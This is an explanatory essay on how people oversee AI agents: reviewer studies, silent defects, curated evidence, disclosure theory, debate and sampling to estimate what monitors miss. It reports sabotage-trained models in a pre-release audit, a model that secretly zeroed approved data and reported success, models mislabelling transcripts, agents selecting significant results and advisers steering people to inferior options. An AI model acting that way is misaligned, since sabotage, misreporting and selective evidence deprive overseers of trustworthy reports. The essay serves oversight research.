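Participants still learned something from the agent's process. One found an error because the flowchart never showed the agent checking whether a review's author had a child, which the task required. Others felt lost when the specification separated the requirements from the steps. A sensible process rules out major mistakes, but people also took it as evidence that the agent had got the details right.

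Participants also wanted to see what the agent had looked for and failed to find. A trace mainly lists actions, so it may not clearly show that the agent never found a price. One participant ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent "seemed to be unable to find", while the other summaries suggested unjustified confidence. In the aquarium task, a line such as "youth price not found, estimated" would have shown the reader what to check.

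Such a line can't cover a source the agent never thought to try. A participant in the third study said they could check whether particular facts were right but not whether the search was complete.

### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

In the third study, the researchers linked the specification to the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong, and the researchers balanced the order and the tasks.

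Participants who caught an error did so faster with the new interface, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271 (Hedges' g = −0.65, where g is Cohen's d corrected for small samples). Accuracy rose only from 73% to 77% (g = 0.18). When participants missed an error, they were more confident in their verdict with the new interface, at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6 (g = 0.85).

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. They also imply that the small gain in accuracy came entirely from the right answers, of which participants rejected two with the ordinary trace and none with the new one.

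Confidence also became less useful as a warning of errors. With the ordinary trace, participants' confidence averaged 5.0 when they accepted a right answer and 3.6 when they accepted a wrong one. With the new interface, the averages were 4.7 and 4.8. A second review of low-confidence approvals would therefore have caught some errors with the ordinary trace, but low confidence would have been little help in finding errors with the new interface.

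The green ticks may have contributed. To imitate a tool that relies on the agent's account, the researchers ticked every requirement that the agent claimed in its trace to have met, so false claims got the same tick as true ones.

The study had 12 participants, so all these estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so a real improvement is possible. The interval for speed includes zero, and the interval for confidence barely excludes it (0.01 to 1.88). Participants could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have narrowed the difference between the interfaces.

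The agent ran on GPT-4o in the second study and GPT-5 in the third, and both are now well behind the best models. Current agents probably make fewer such errors, but people won't necessarily catch more of those that remain. At least half the answers in these two studies were wrong, and the participants' only job was to judge them. In visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect), which suggests that reviewers would miss a larger share of errors if only one answer in 100 were wrong.

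### A diagram that did help

Reviewers did better with a graph of the agent's run in *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed finished runs, sometimes with only a chat view (the request, a list of completed steps and the output) and sometimes with the graph added. They judged the run correctly in 7 of 23 sessions (30%) with the chat view alone and in 15 of 23 (65%) with the graph.

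Participants could click on any step in the graph to see what went into it and what came out. The graph was also compared with a chat view that had no detailed trace, which made an improvement easier to show. The graph helped most when the error changed the graph's shape. In one task, the agent posted the irrelevant news articles to a chat channel and filed the relevant ones in a spreadsheet, because the request had mixed up the two groups. One of six people noticed the error with the chat view, and five of six noticed it with the graph. When the agent mistook a fictional place in a CV for a European one, the graph looked normal, and two of six people noticed the error with the chat view and three of six with the graph.

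How people checked seemed to matter even more. Those who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10 sessions, while those who compared sources, such as the request and the output, were right in 17 of 23. Neither of the two people who relied on the graph alone was right. One participant who missed an error had counted three CVs in the folder and three rows in the spreadsheet, and assumed the task had worked. The participant compared this to trusting the summary on a bank statement without checking each entry.

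Every run in the study contained an error, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 100%. The results therefore can't show whether the graph would also have caused false alarms.

### Defects that pass the checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an agent's work contains an error but nothing looks wrong. Thirty-six programmers each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent and had to make each program pass a set of automated checks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it contained an error that made the checks fail. In the other two it contained a silent defect, an error that triggers no visible warning and that the provided checks don't catch. The programmers were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

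Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). They had the unfiltered code on screen and could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent about it. But most of them would have needed to produce new evidence to find the defect.

A test can expose a defect only if the faulty program gives a different result from a correct one. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total the charges on gym members' accounts, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing it on a $50 charge with no refund wouldn't reveal the defect, because a correct program would also give $50. Testing it on a $50 charge followed by a $50 refund could, because the code would give $50 instead of $0.

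The researchers traced how far participants got:

| Stage | Tasks that reached it |
|---|---|
| Code contained a silent defect | 71 |
| Participant did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Participant examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| The result exposed the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| Participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these stages. The largest loss came when people did extra checks that had little to do with the task, such as rerunning the example provided or asking the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. This happened in 23 cases. In 34 of the 43 failures, participants never produced a result that would have exposed the defect. In five they produced one but misread it, and in four they recognised the defect but couldn't fix it.

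This is a form of premature closure. Nearly all the participants did some extra checking, so telling people to check more would not address the problem. They needed to ask which requirement the existing checks had left untested. One participant who succeeded noticed that the example provided never mixed capital and small letters, tried mixing them, and saw the program fail.

### Confidence, time and skill

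Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had found the defect. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants spent much longer on tasks where they caught the defect (10.8 minutes on average) than on tasks where they missed it (5.8 minutes), but they also had to repair the defects they caught, which took time. Longer checks didn't guarantee success either. On a task where the program wrongly merged back-to-back gym classes, participants spent 8.7 minutes on average, and only one of 12 fixed the defect. On the refund task, they spent 6.1 minutes on average, and nine of 12 succeeded. Requiring reviewers to spend ten minutes on each case would therefore be a weak safeguard.

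People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, at least when comparing ratings from the same person. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their thoroughness nearly a point higher, out of five, for the one they caught. But they gave these ratings afterwards, and finding a defect may have made them feel thorough.

Programming skill also seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of agents erodes the skills that oversight requires. If they are right, a team could get better at using agents while getting worse at catching the agents' mistakes. This experiment can't test their claim because it measured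 each person's skill only once.

Halfway through, participants saw which of their first three programs had actually worked. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checks about as often as before, but recognised more of the defects. Practice could explain some of this gain. Their confidence hardly changed, so the feedback may have improved their checking without making them better at judging when they had missed a defect.

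### Alertness after a visible failure

Seeing a failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a task whose checks had failed, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between.

Only six people supplied those 11 cases, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty, but they call the evidence suggestive. Overall, participants caught about the same share of silent defects before seeing a visible failure (39%) as after (40%). If the effect is real, it is a problem for anyone overseeing a reliable agent, because most of its tasks will follow a success.

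### Developers' shortcuts

The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed took similar shortcuts, relying on plans, passing tests and agents' summaries instead of the work itself. In unfamiliar areas, they often trusted the agent because they had little basis for questioning it. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and thinking the code "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt safer if they agreed.

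These shortcuts save a lot of time and usually work. Developers said that after every correction they had to review the code again, because the agent might have changed something else. But passing tests, by definition, don't reveal silent defects, and the agent's report covers little of the run. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found that closing reports in real coding sessions mentioned about one action in eleven.

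Many developers also tried to prevent errors before the agent started, by listing what it must never delete, agreeing on a plan or splitting the job into small pieces that they could test separately. This makes sense when later checks are unreliable, because nobody has to catch a deletion if the agent can't delete the file.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports more recent habits from interviews and a survey of software practitioners. About 31% of survey respondents reviewed an agent's changes step by step, while 70% said they paid close attention to its requests for permission. Participants tended to supervise an agent less closely as their confidence in it grew.

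Watching an agent live can also distract people from the page it is working on. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites designed to manipulate visitors, for example with preselected options. They had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions, and concentrated on working out what it was doing. This made them more likely to overlook the manipulation on the page.

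### What a person found that the automated report left out

A person reading transcripts can sometimes add a lot. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and included two harmless models for comparison. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 transcripts, summarised and scored each one, and wrote an overall report on every model. A researcher who does this job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

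The researcher identified all five models correctly. The automated reports and average scores alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts from the other two contained clear evidence, and the summaries and scores of those transcripts almost always reflected it. But the automated auditor lost this evidence when it combined thousands of results, many of which showed other kinds of erratic behaviour.

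An average can hide a few serious cases. Suppose that 20 of 2,000 transcripts score 9 out of 10 for sabotage and the rest average 2. The overall average is 2.07, close to a harmless model's. The researcher avoided this problem by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Scores for bizarre behaviour were a useful guide, although they didn't measure sabotage directly.

The researcher had several advantages over the programmers who missed silent defects. The researcher knew that some of the models might be saboteurs and had scores showing which transcripts to read first. A single transcript could also contain proof of sabotage, whereas the programmers had to devise a test to prove a defect.

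The exercise involved one auditor and five models, and its design affected how much the human reading added. The harmless models behaved worse than those Anthropic releases. If they had behaved as well, average scores would have exposed all three saboteurs without a person's help. However, a model that only did slightly poor work might leave no incriminating transcript to find. Treutlein and colleagues suggest auditors would then have to compare its average performance across many tasks, but they had not seen their automated auditor do this effectively.

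## What can be concluded from evidence that someone else selected?

The researcher who identified Anthropic's three saboteur models chose which transcripts to read, but most overseers read what a curator has chosen for them. How much they can conclude depends on the selection rule, the rule the curator uses to decide what to show. The same pages may be good evidence that a run was safe under one rule and no evidence under another.

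### Five clean pages

Suppose that 10% of an agent's runs are bad, and that in a bad run one page in ten shows it. Each run fills hundreds of pages. A curator sends the overseer five pages from one run, and all five are clean. By Bayes' rule,

P(bad | five clean pages) = 0.1 × L / (0.1 × L + 0.9),

where L is the chance that a bad run would yield five clean pages under the curator's rule. A good run always yields them.

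If the curator picked the pages at random, L is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and the chance that the run is bad falls from 10% to about 6%. If it picked the cleanest pages, the chance stays at 10%, because every bad run contains plenty of clean pages. If it picked the most suspicious pages and they are still clean, the chance falls close to zero. The table also covers a curator that looks for suspicious pages but sometimes misses them, and one whose selection rule the overseer doesn't know.

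| Selection rule | L | Chance that the run is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Random pages | 59% | 6.2% |
| Cleanest pages | 100% | 10% |
| Most suspicious pages, with no misses | 0% | 0% |
| Most suspicious pages, but finds none in 30% of bad runs | 30% | 3.2% |
| Unknown: random or cleanest, equally likely | 80% | 8.1% |

Whether asking for more pages helps depends on how the pages are chosen. If they are chosen at random, 23 clean pages bring the chance that the run is bad below 1%. But a bad run of 500 pages has 450 clean ones, so a curator that picks the cleanest pages could send all 450 and the overseer would learn nothing about whether the run is bad.

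Few real curators deliberately choose only pages that show no misconduct, but a summary of a run's typical steps can hide misconduct almost as well, because misconduct is seldom typical. A queue sorted by suspicion puts misconduct near the top, provided the scores are good. The selection rule can also change when someone passes the evidence on. Staff at a company may see the transcripts its monitors found most suspicious, while the public sees the examples the company decided to publish. METR's reviewers thought worse of Anthropic's monitoring after reading examples that were, for whatever reason, withheld from the public version.

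### Selection that nobody asked for

An agent can select evidence without being told to. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) reports repeated runs in which coding agents redid Card and Krueger's study of the minimum wage and fast-food jobs. The agents' decisions included how to measure employment. They chose each of the four main measures at least twice as often, and up to 12.6 times as often, when it gave the most statistically significant result as when it did not.

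An overseer who reads only the final analysis can't see this. If the minimum wage had no effect and the four measures were independent, at least one would look significant at the usual 5% level in 19% of cases (1 − 0.95⁴). The measures overlap, so the true figure is lower, but it is above the 5% that the reader assumes. One advantage of agents over human researchers is that anyone with the data can rerun an agent many times and see which results it tends to pick.

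A reader's conclusion also depends on which part of the work they see. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), agents received a prompt that favoured a verdict supporting the hypothesis. One agent's numerical estimates barely changed, yet its written conclusions almost always supported the hypothesis. Only three of its runs clearly relaxed a standard, for example by deciding that 16 of 18 effects in the expected direction would be enough. More often the agent planned less explicitly, which left it free to decide later what counted as support. An overseer would think the prompt had almost no effect if they saw only the estimates, but that the agent had obeyed it almost completely if they saw only the conclusions.

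### When silence reveals bad news

Overseers can sometimes learn from what a curator doesn't show. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that people with bad news can't hide it by staying silent.

Suppose each run has a safety score from 1 to 5, with every score equally likely. The curator knows the score and wants the overseer to think it is as high as possible. It can show the score or withhold it, but it can't show a false one.

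1. If curators never showed scores, the overseer would guess the average, 3. A curator with a 4 or 5 would do better by showing it.
2. Silence would then mean a score of 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so a curator with a 3 should show it too.
3. Silence would now mean 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5, so a curator with a 2 should show it.
4. Only a curator with a 1 has nothing to gain by speaking, and the overseer can treat silence as a 1.

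Economists call this unravelling. It would be very useful in oversight, because the overseer would learn everything without opening a log. But it depends on several assumptions, and any of them can be false.

The curator must be unable to lie, but agents sometimes report success after failing. There must also be no disadvantage in showing the score, but a company may have to keep a transcript confidential for security reasons, so it may have an innocent reason for staying silent. The overseer must know what impression the curator wants to give. If some curators want a run to look safe and others want to seem vigilant, silence is hard to interpret. Finally, the overseer must draw the inference from silence, and the curator must expect the overseer to do so.

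The remaining premise is that the overseer knows the curator has a score to show. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 what happens when this fails. Suppose there is an even chance that the curator never had a score. If curators with a 1 or 2 keep quiet, the overseer's best guess after silence is

(0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) / (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 2.6.

That is better than a 1 or a 2, so curators with those scores gain by staying silent, while those with a 3 or more still show it. Unravelling stops partway because curators hiding bad news look the same as those with nothing to report.

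Anthropic's switched-off filter provided the same cover by accident. Requiring a curator to state how much it examined would remove it.

Direct questions can also help. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, simulated an AI lab in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had objected to an experiment. In one run, the model secretly replaced the approved data with zeros, so that the experiment had no effect, and posted a summary saying the job had completed successfully. When the fictional project lead asked whether the job had used the approved data and whether the summary had left out any local changes, the model admitted what it had done. The questions forced it to either confess or lie, so they might not have worked on a model more willing to lie. This is also a single run from a search for striking failures, so it shows that specific questions can work but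 not how often they do.

### People discount selection too little

Even when the premises hold, people may not draw the right conclusion from silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people played a game much like the one with the safety scores. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, and a receiver then guessed it. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate.

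Senders revealed high numbers and withheld lower ones. Receivers were somewhat suspicious of silence, but not enough, so they guessed too high on average. Senders predicted these guesses fairly accurately, so withholding a low number was a sensible choice. Receivers became more sceptical when they were repeatedly told what silent senders had withheld, but overseers seldom get such feedback.

In Benjamin Enke's *What You See Is All There Is* (2020), participants had to estimate the average of a set of numbers, but mostly saw those that agreed with their own first guess. They had the information they needed to correct for this, but a substantial fraction simply averaged the numbers they saw. Further tests indicated that many of these people never thought of the missing numbers, and that the mistake was more common when the calculation was more complex.

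A review tool could produce the same problem if it learned that a reviewer thinks an agent is safe and showed entries that fit this view. The experiments used abstract numbers and small payments, and professional overseers may be more suspicious of a curator than students are of a computer. But a log with thousands of entries is much more complex than a short list of numbers. If people don't think about the missing evidence, a general warning that "this selection may be biased" will probably help less than a line such as "12 of 900 steps shown, chosen by the agent".

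### A truthful test that steers the judge

A curator can influence even someone who reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the curator selects evidence. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Thirty per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and the prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. The prosecutor can choose any investigation but has to report its result honestly.

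Without an investigation, the judge convicts nobody, because each defendant is probably innocent. A perfect investigation leads to 30 convictions out of 100 defendants. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Exactly half of these 60 defendants are guilty, so the judge convicts them all. The judge knows that half of these convictions are wrong but can't do better with the available evidence.

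A filter can steer a reviewer in the same way. Suppose that 180 of 900 runs are bad, and a reviewer clears a run if it has at most a 10% chance of being bad. Without a filter, the reviewer would have to investigate all 900. A company that wants as many runs cleared as possible could choose a filter that passes all 720 good runs and 80 of the bad ones. Of the 800 runs it passes, 10% are bad, so the reviewer clears them all. With a perfect filter, the reviewer would clear only the 720 good runs.

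Nobody has lied, and the reviewer may know the filter's exact error rate, but the company has had no reason to make the filter better than the reviewer demands. If the reviewer had insisted in advance on a chance of no more than 5%, the company could have let through at most 37 bad runs. A strict standard therefore changes which filter is worth building, as well as making reviewers careful.

The argument assumes that the prosecutor commits to an investigation before knowing how it will turn out, that the judge knows how the investigation works, and that the prosecutor reports the result whatever it is. If the prosecutor could announce "guilty" each time, the judge would ignore the announcement and convict nobody. A prosecutor who could run several investigations and report only the most damning would leave the judge with the same problem as an overseer who receives the cleanest pages.

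A company roughly meets these conditions if it fixes a filter's threshold in advance, publishes the filter's error rates and reports every result. An agent that decides run by run what to mention in its summary doesn't meet them, so the example is a better guide to how a company might choose its monitors than to how an agent might describe its own work.

### An agent that argued for one option

According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the important decisions. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what.

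The participants spent about an hour working with Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8. They estimated how well an advisory programme for farms had worked and recommended whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end it. This required four analytical decisions, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. For each decision, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. It had hidden instructions to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The participants didn't know that anyone had assigned it a position.

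On the four analytical decisions, they chose the agent's option 86% of the time. A coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, so they would have matched it 50% of the time if the agent had had no influence. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured its rival. If nobody reacted against the agent, the coin flip determined about 72% of these choices, and the other 28% would have been the same whichever option the agent favoured. The agent influenced these choices far more than search summaries influenced people's attitudes to health topics, though the tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

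Some participants may have had no view until the agent supplied one. Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, a German news report on the trial, notes that the agent gave its view first in 77% of decisions. In 39%, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

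The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But different analytical decisions led towards different recommendations. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned positions alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always predicting the more common one. Someone who guarded against the agent's influence only at the final decision would therefore have missed much of it.

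Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake in itself. But the agent would have made an honest case for the other option if the coin had landed differently, so its recommendation was no evidence that the option it favoured was better. The participants could still judge the arguments on their merits, but they mostly heard arguments for one side. Even if each argument was sound, the selection could still be misleading, as with the clean pages in the invented example.

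A manager reading the participants' explanations would have struggled to see any of this. Only 15% of participants mentioned the agent in any answer, although 77% repeated its arguments, sometimes nearly word for word. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. So a human expert's signature is weaker evidence of an independent check than it appears.

The trial used one task with synthetic data. Participants knew the methods but not the subject, and specialists in agriculture might have resisted more. Just under a third of participants had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. They also told the agent to take sides, which most developers don't do, but an agent can still favor some options without such instructions. In a separate check, an agent with no assigned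 position chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Many analysts using that agent could make the same choices while each believed they had reached them independently.

Neither option in this trial was wrong, so the trial can't show whether people follow an agent to a worse one. Sabour, Liu and colleagues tested this by giving some AI advisers a hidden aim of promoting inferior options in everyday financial and emotional decisions, and comparing them with a neutral adviser. *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports that the hidden aim raised the odds that the 233 participants would prefer an inferior option by roughly five to eight times. In the financial scenarios, 79–87% of participants still called these advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. People's satisfaction with a curator is therefore a poor guide to how it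 selects what they see.

### Do competing curators correct each other?

An AI that selects evidence could have aims of its own. Lynch and colleagues describe simulations in which models mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened next, though the researchers were looking for such failures.

One response is to use several curators with opposing interests. Milgrom and John Roberts made the theoretical case for this in 1986, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*. Suppose one party wants a run cleared, another wants it stopped, both know all the facts, and neither can fake evidence. Any fact that matters helps one of them, so that party will disclose it. The overseer doesn't have to be suspicious of silence, which makes this safer than relying on unravelling.

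*Eliciting Information from Opposing Factions* (2022) studies a harder case, in which each side wants its preferred outcome whatever the facts are, and the decision-maker can't pay for honesty or audit the claims. It finds that the decision-maker can still learn a substantial amount, but that giving the informants weak sympathy for the decision-maker's goals can make them less informative. So two slightly more cooperative curators won't necessarily tell a company more than two committed to opposite outcomes. Unlike the decision-maker in this model, overseers of AI systems can also check claims against the log if they spend the resources on an audit.

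These results assume that each side knows the facts. Suppose one curator in the earlier example searches for suspicious pages but finds none in 30% of bad runs. If it shows five clean pages, there is still a 3.2% chance that the run is bad. A second curator with the same error rate that also found nothing would cut this to about 1% if their misses were independent, because both would miss only 9% of bad runs. If they always missed the same runs, the chance would stay at 3.2%, however hard they competed. Models tend to omit the same information, so the actual figure is probably between the two. Two curators that read an agent's reasoning could also both be misled by a false statement in it, as Anthropic's offline monitor was.

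Debate is the best-studied way of making AI systems compete. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for opposing answers and point out flaws in each other's arguments, while a person decides which is right. They hoped that the person could judge the debate even on a question too hard to answer alone, since defending a lie should be harder than exposing one.

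Several experiments have tested this with questions about long stories that the judge couldn't read. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), the debaters were people. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. With a single adviser, 52% of the errors occurred because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence, which is the kind of failure a rival debater is supposed to prevent.

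*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used language models as the debaters. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. A tool confirmed which of the debaters' quotations came from the story, so judges could rule out invented evidence and concentrate on whether the selection was misleading.

The advantage is less consistent in other tasks. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weaker models judge stronger ones. Debate beat a single adviser in every task when the adviser was randomly assigned a side to argue. Judges also did better with debate than alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but results were mixed otherwise. The benefit when judges can't read the text is encouraging for oversight, because a reviewer usually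 can't read the whole log.

These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and stronger debaters could change the results in either direction. They might find more of each other's errors, or they might make arguments so long and complex that an honest opponent knows something is wrong but can't find the faulty step. Researchers call the second possibility the obfuscated arguments problem.

The questions in these experiments also had known answers, and the stories were short enough for both debaters to read in full. An overseer's log may contain millions of words, and the overseer may have no more specific question than whether anything went wrong. If a critic never finds the swapped refund figures, it can't bring them up in a debate.

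A critic rewarded for winning will also attack harmless runs. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 runs are bad, and the critic makes a convincing case against 70 of the bad runs and 180 of the 900 good ones. The overseer then has 250 accusations, of which 180 are false. A defender could rebut many of the false ones, but the overseer would have to judge all 250 debates to find out which.

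## How can overseers find out what the filter has missed?

Reviewers who read only what a filter flags can learn how many of its flags are false alarms, but not how many problems it missed. To estimate the misses, they have to read some of what the filter left unflagged, plant problems of their own, or compare the filter with a second one.

### Verification bias

In the invented example of 100,000 transcripts, suppose reviewers read all 1,000 flagged transcripts in full and find 80 problems. The filter's precision is then 8%, but its recall depends on how many problems the whole log contains, which the reviewers still don't know. Recall would be 80% if the log held 100 problems and 8% if it held 1,000.

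Medical researchers have the same difficulty. Doctors usually order a biopsy after an abnormal scan but not after a normal one, so nobody learns whether the patients with normal scans had cancer. A study that counts only the patients who had a biopsy has verification bias, which usually makes the scan look better at finding disease than it is. According to Catalog of Bias' *Verification bias*, the estimated sensitivity (recall) of a stool test for bowel cancer was 70% in studies with this flaw and 36% in studies without it.

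Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, explain the usual correction with an invented clinic that scans 500 people. Of the 100 people with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy anyway, and 5 turn out to have cancer. Among people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But the 40 people stand in for 400, so their 5 cancers suggest 50 in the whole group. Scaling up both groups gives

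(50/75 × 100) / (50/75 × 100 + 5/40 × 400) = 67 / (67 + 50) = 57%.

The correction works only if the 40 people were typical of the 400. An overseer can make sure of this by choosing unflagged transcripts at random, rather than using ones that someone opened because of a complaint.

### Reading a random sample

The filter left 99,000 transcripts unflagged, and 20 of them contain a problem. If staff read 1,000 of these at random, the chance that they find none of the 20 is

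(1 − 1,000/99,000)^20 = 82%.

A sample with no problems still puts an upper limit on how many the filter is likely to have missed. By the rule of three, if n randomly chosen items contain no problems, the true rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Here, that limit is 3/1,000 of 99,000 items, or about 297 problems. If the filter had missed that many, its recall would be only 21%.

| Transcripts read | Chance of finding none of the 20 | Hidden problems that a clean sample still allows | Reading time at 20 minutes each |
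|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82% | 300 | 330 hours |
| 2,400 | 61% | 125 | 800 hours |
| 5,000 | 35% | 60 | 1,670 hours |
| 15,000 | 4% | 20 | 5,000 hours |

To rule out more than 20 hidden problems, staff would need to read about 15,000 items and find no problems in any of them, which would take one person two and a half years. If there were 20 hidden problems, staff would probably find at least one, because a sample that large would contain three of them on average.

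Small samples also give unstable estimates. If the sample of 1,000 contains one problem, that problem represents an estimated 99, and the estimated recall drops from 100% to 45%. No possible result comes close to the true 80%. Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in medicine, with an example in which finding one missed cancer instead of two raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. They conclude that the standard corrections are inadequate when a study finds few missed cases, as is usual with a good screening test.

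A sample of 1,000 is still worth reading when a company has no idea how well its filter works, because it would almost certainly expose a filter that had missed 1,000 problems. Fifteen weekly samples of 1,000 are together as informative as one sample of 15,000, as long as the filter and the agents stay much the same.

### Elusion tests in lawsuits

Lawyers have used this method for years. Each side in a US lawsuit has to hand over relevant documents, and a company may use keywords or a trained model to search hundreds of thousands of emails for them. In an elusion test, the company then reads a random sample of what the search left out, often about 2,400 documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) traces this number to a calculation that gives 95% confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points, and calls the profession's attachment to it odd. For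 99,000 transcripts, two percentage points is 1,980 transcripts, about twenty times the number of problems in the whole example. The margin is narrower when problems are rare, but even if a sample of that size contained no problems, there could still be about 125 among the 99,000. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) concludes that such samples may reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success.

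The elusion rate can also be low just because problems are rare. In the example, the rate is 20 in 99,000, or 0.02%, but even a filter that never flagged anything would have a rate of only 0.1%.

In the patent dispute *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, Deal Genius read 2,397 of the roughly 600,000 documents its searches had left out and found two relevant ones, a rate of 0.08%. A court-appointed special master estimated that about 530 relevant documents remained, but with only two finds, the true number could have been anywhere from about 70 to 2,000. The latest searches had produced just 54 documents, so they may have missed far more than they found.

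O2COOL then proposed another search, which included two people's names. It returned 28 documents, all relevant and none in the sample. The special master considered this a reason to doubt the elusion test, and in July 2023 ordered Deal Genius to review the results of one more search. The order was sensible, because a targeted search is a better way to find missed documents than a random sample, which helps estimate how many remain. But the 28 documents are weak evidence against the test. The sample covered only one document in 250, so even a perfectly random one would have missed all 28 about 89% of the time.

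### When people misread the sample

Random sampling doesn't help if the people reading the transcripts overlook the problems. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes a 2026 study in which the law firm Redgrave compared two reviews of the same 45,004 documents. A generative AI tool found 88% of the relevant documents, while a team of 24 people using software that learned from their decisions found 64%.

Yet an elusion test had put the second review's recall at 100%, according to ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*. The test sampled only documents that the software had never shown to the team, and found no relevant ones. The team had lost relevant documents by opening them and marking them irrelevant. The article's author advises plaintiffs' lawyers, who benefit from stricter tests. But courts in two recent cases have also refused to accept an elusion test alone, and required samples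 of the documents that reviewers had already read.

An elusion test of an AI monitor would have the same gap. In the example, even a perfect count of the unflagged problems would give a recall of 80%, although staff notice only 45 of the 100 problems. Another 35 are among the 955 flagged transcripts that reviewers cleared after reading a summary. Reading 200 of those transcripts in full should turn up about seven problems. Because problems are about 180 times as common there as among the unflagged transcripts, a company with little time for reading should start with the cleared transcripts.

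Problems are rare in the unflagged sample, and people tend to overlook rare targets. If readers recognise only 60% of the problems they read and find none in a sample of 1,000, up to about 500 problems could still be hidden, instead of 300. A company can measure that percentage by slipping known problems into the sample. It could also have a stronger AI model do the reading, but the result would depend on whether that model misses the same problems as the filter.

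### Sampling where misses are likely

Stratified sampling divides the transcripts into groups and samples some groups more heavily than others. Suppose that 15 of the 20 missed problems are among the 5,000 unflagged transcripts that the filter scored as most suspicious. If staff read 800 of these and 200 of the other 94,000, they would find two or three problems on average, compared with an average of 0.2 in a simple random sample of 1,000.

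To estimate how many problems the filter missed, staff count each problem they find as 1/q problems, where q is the chance that its transcript was sampled. A problem found in the suspicious group counts as 5,000/800, or 6.25, and one found in the other group counts as 94,000/200, or 470. If staff find nothing in the sample from the other group, that group could still contain about 1,400 problems. Stratified sampling therefore measures near misses well, but staff learn little from it about problems that the filter confidently scored as harmless.

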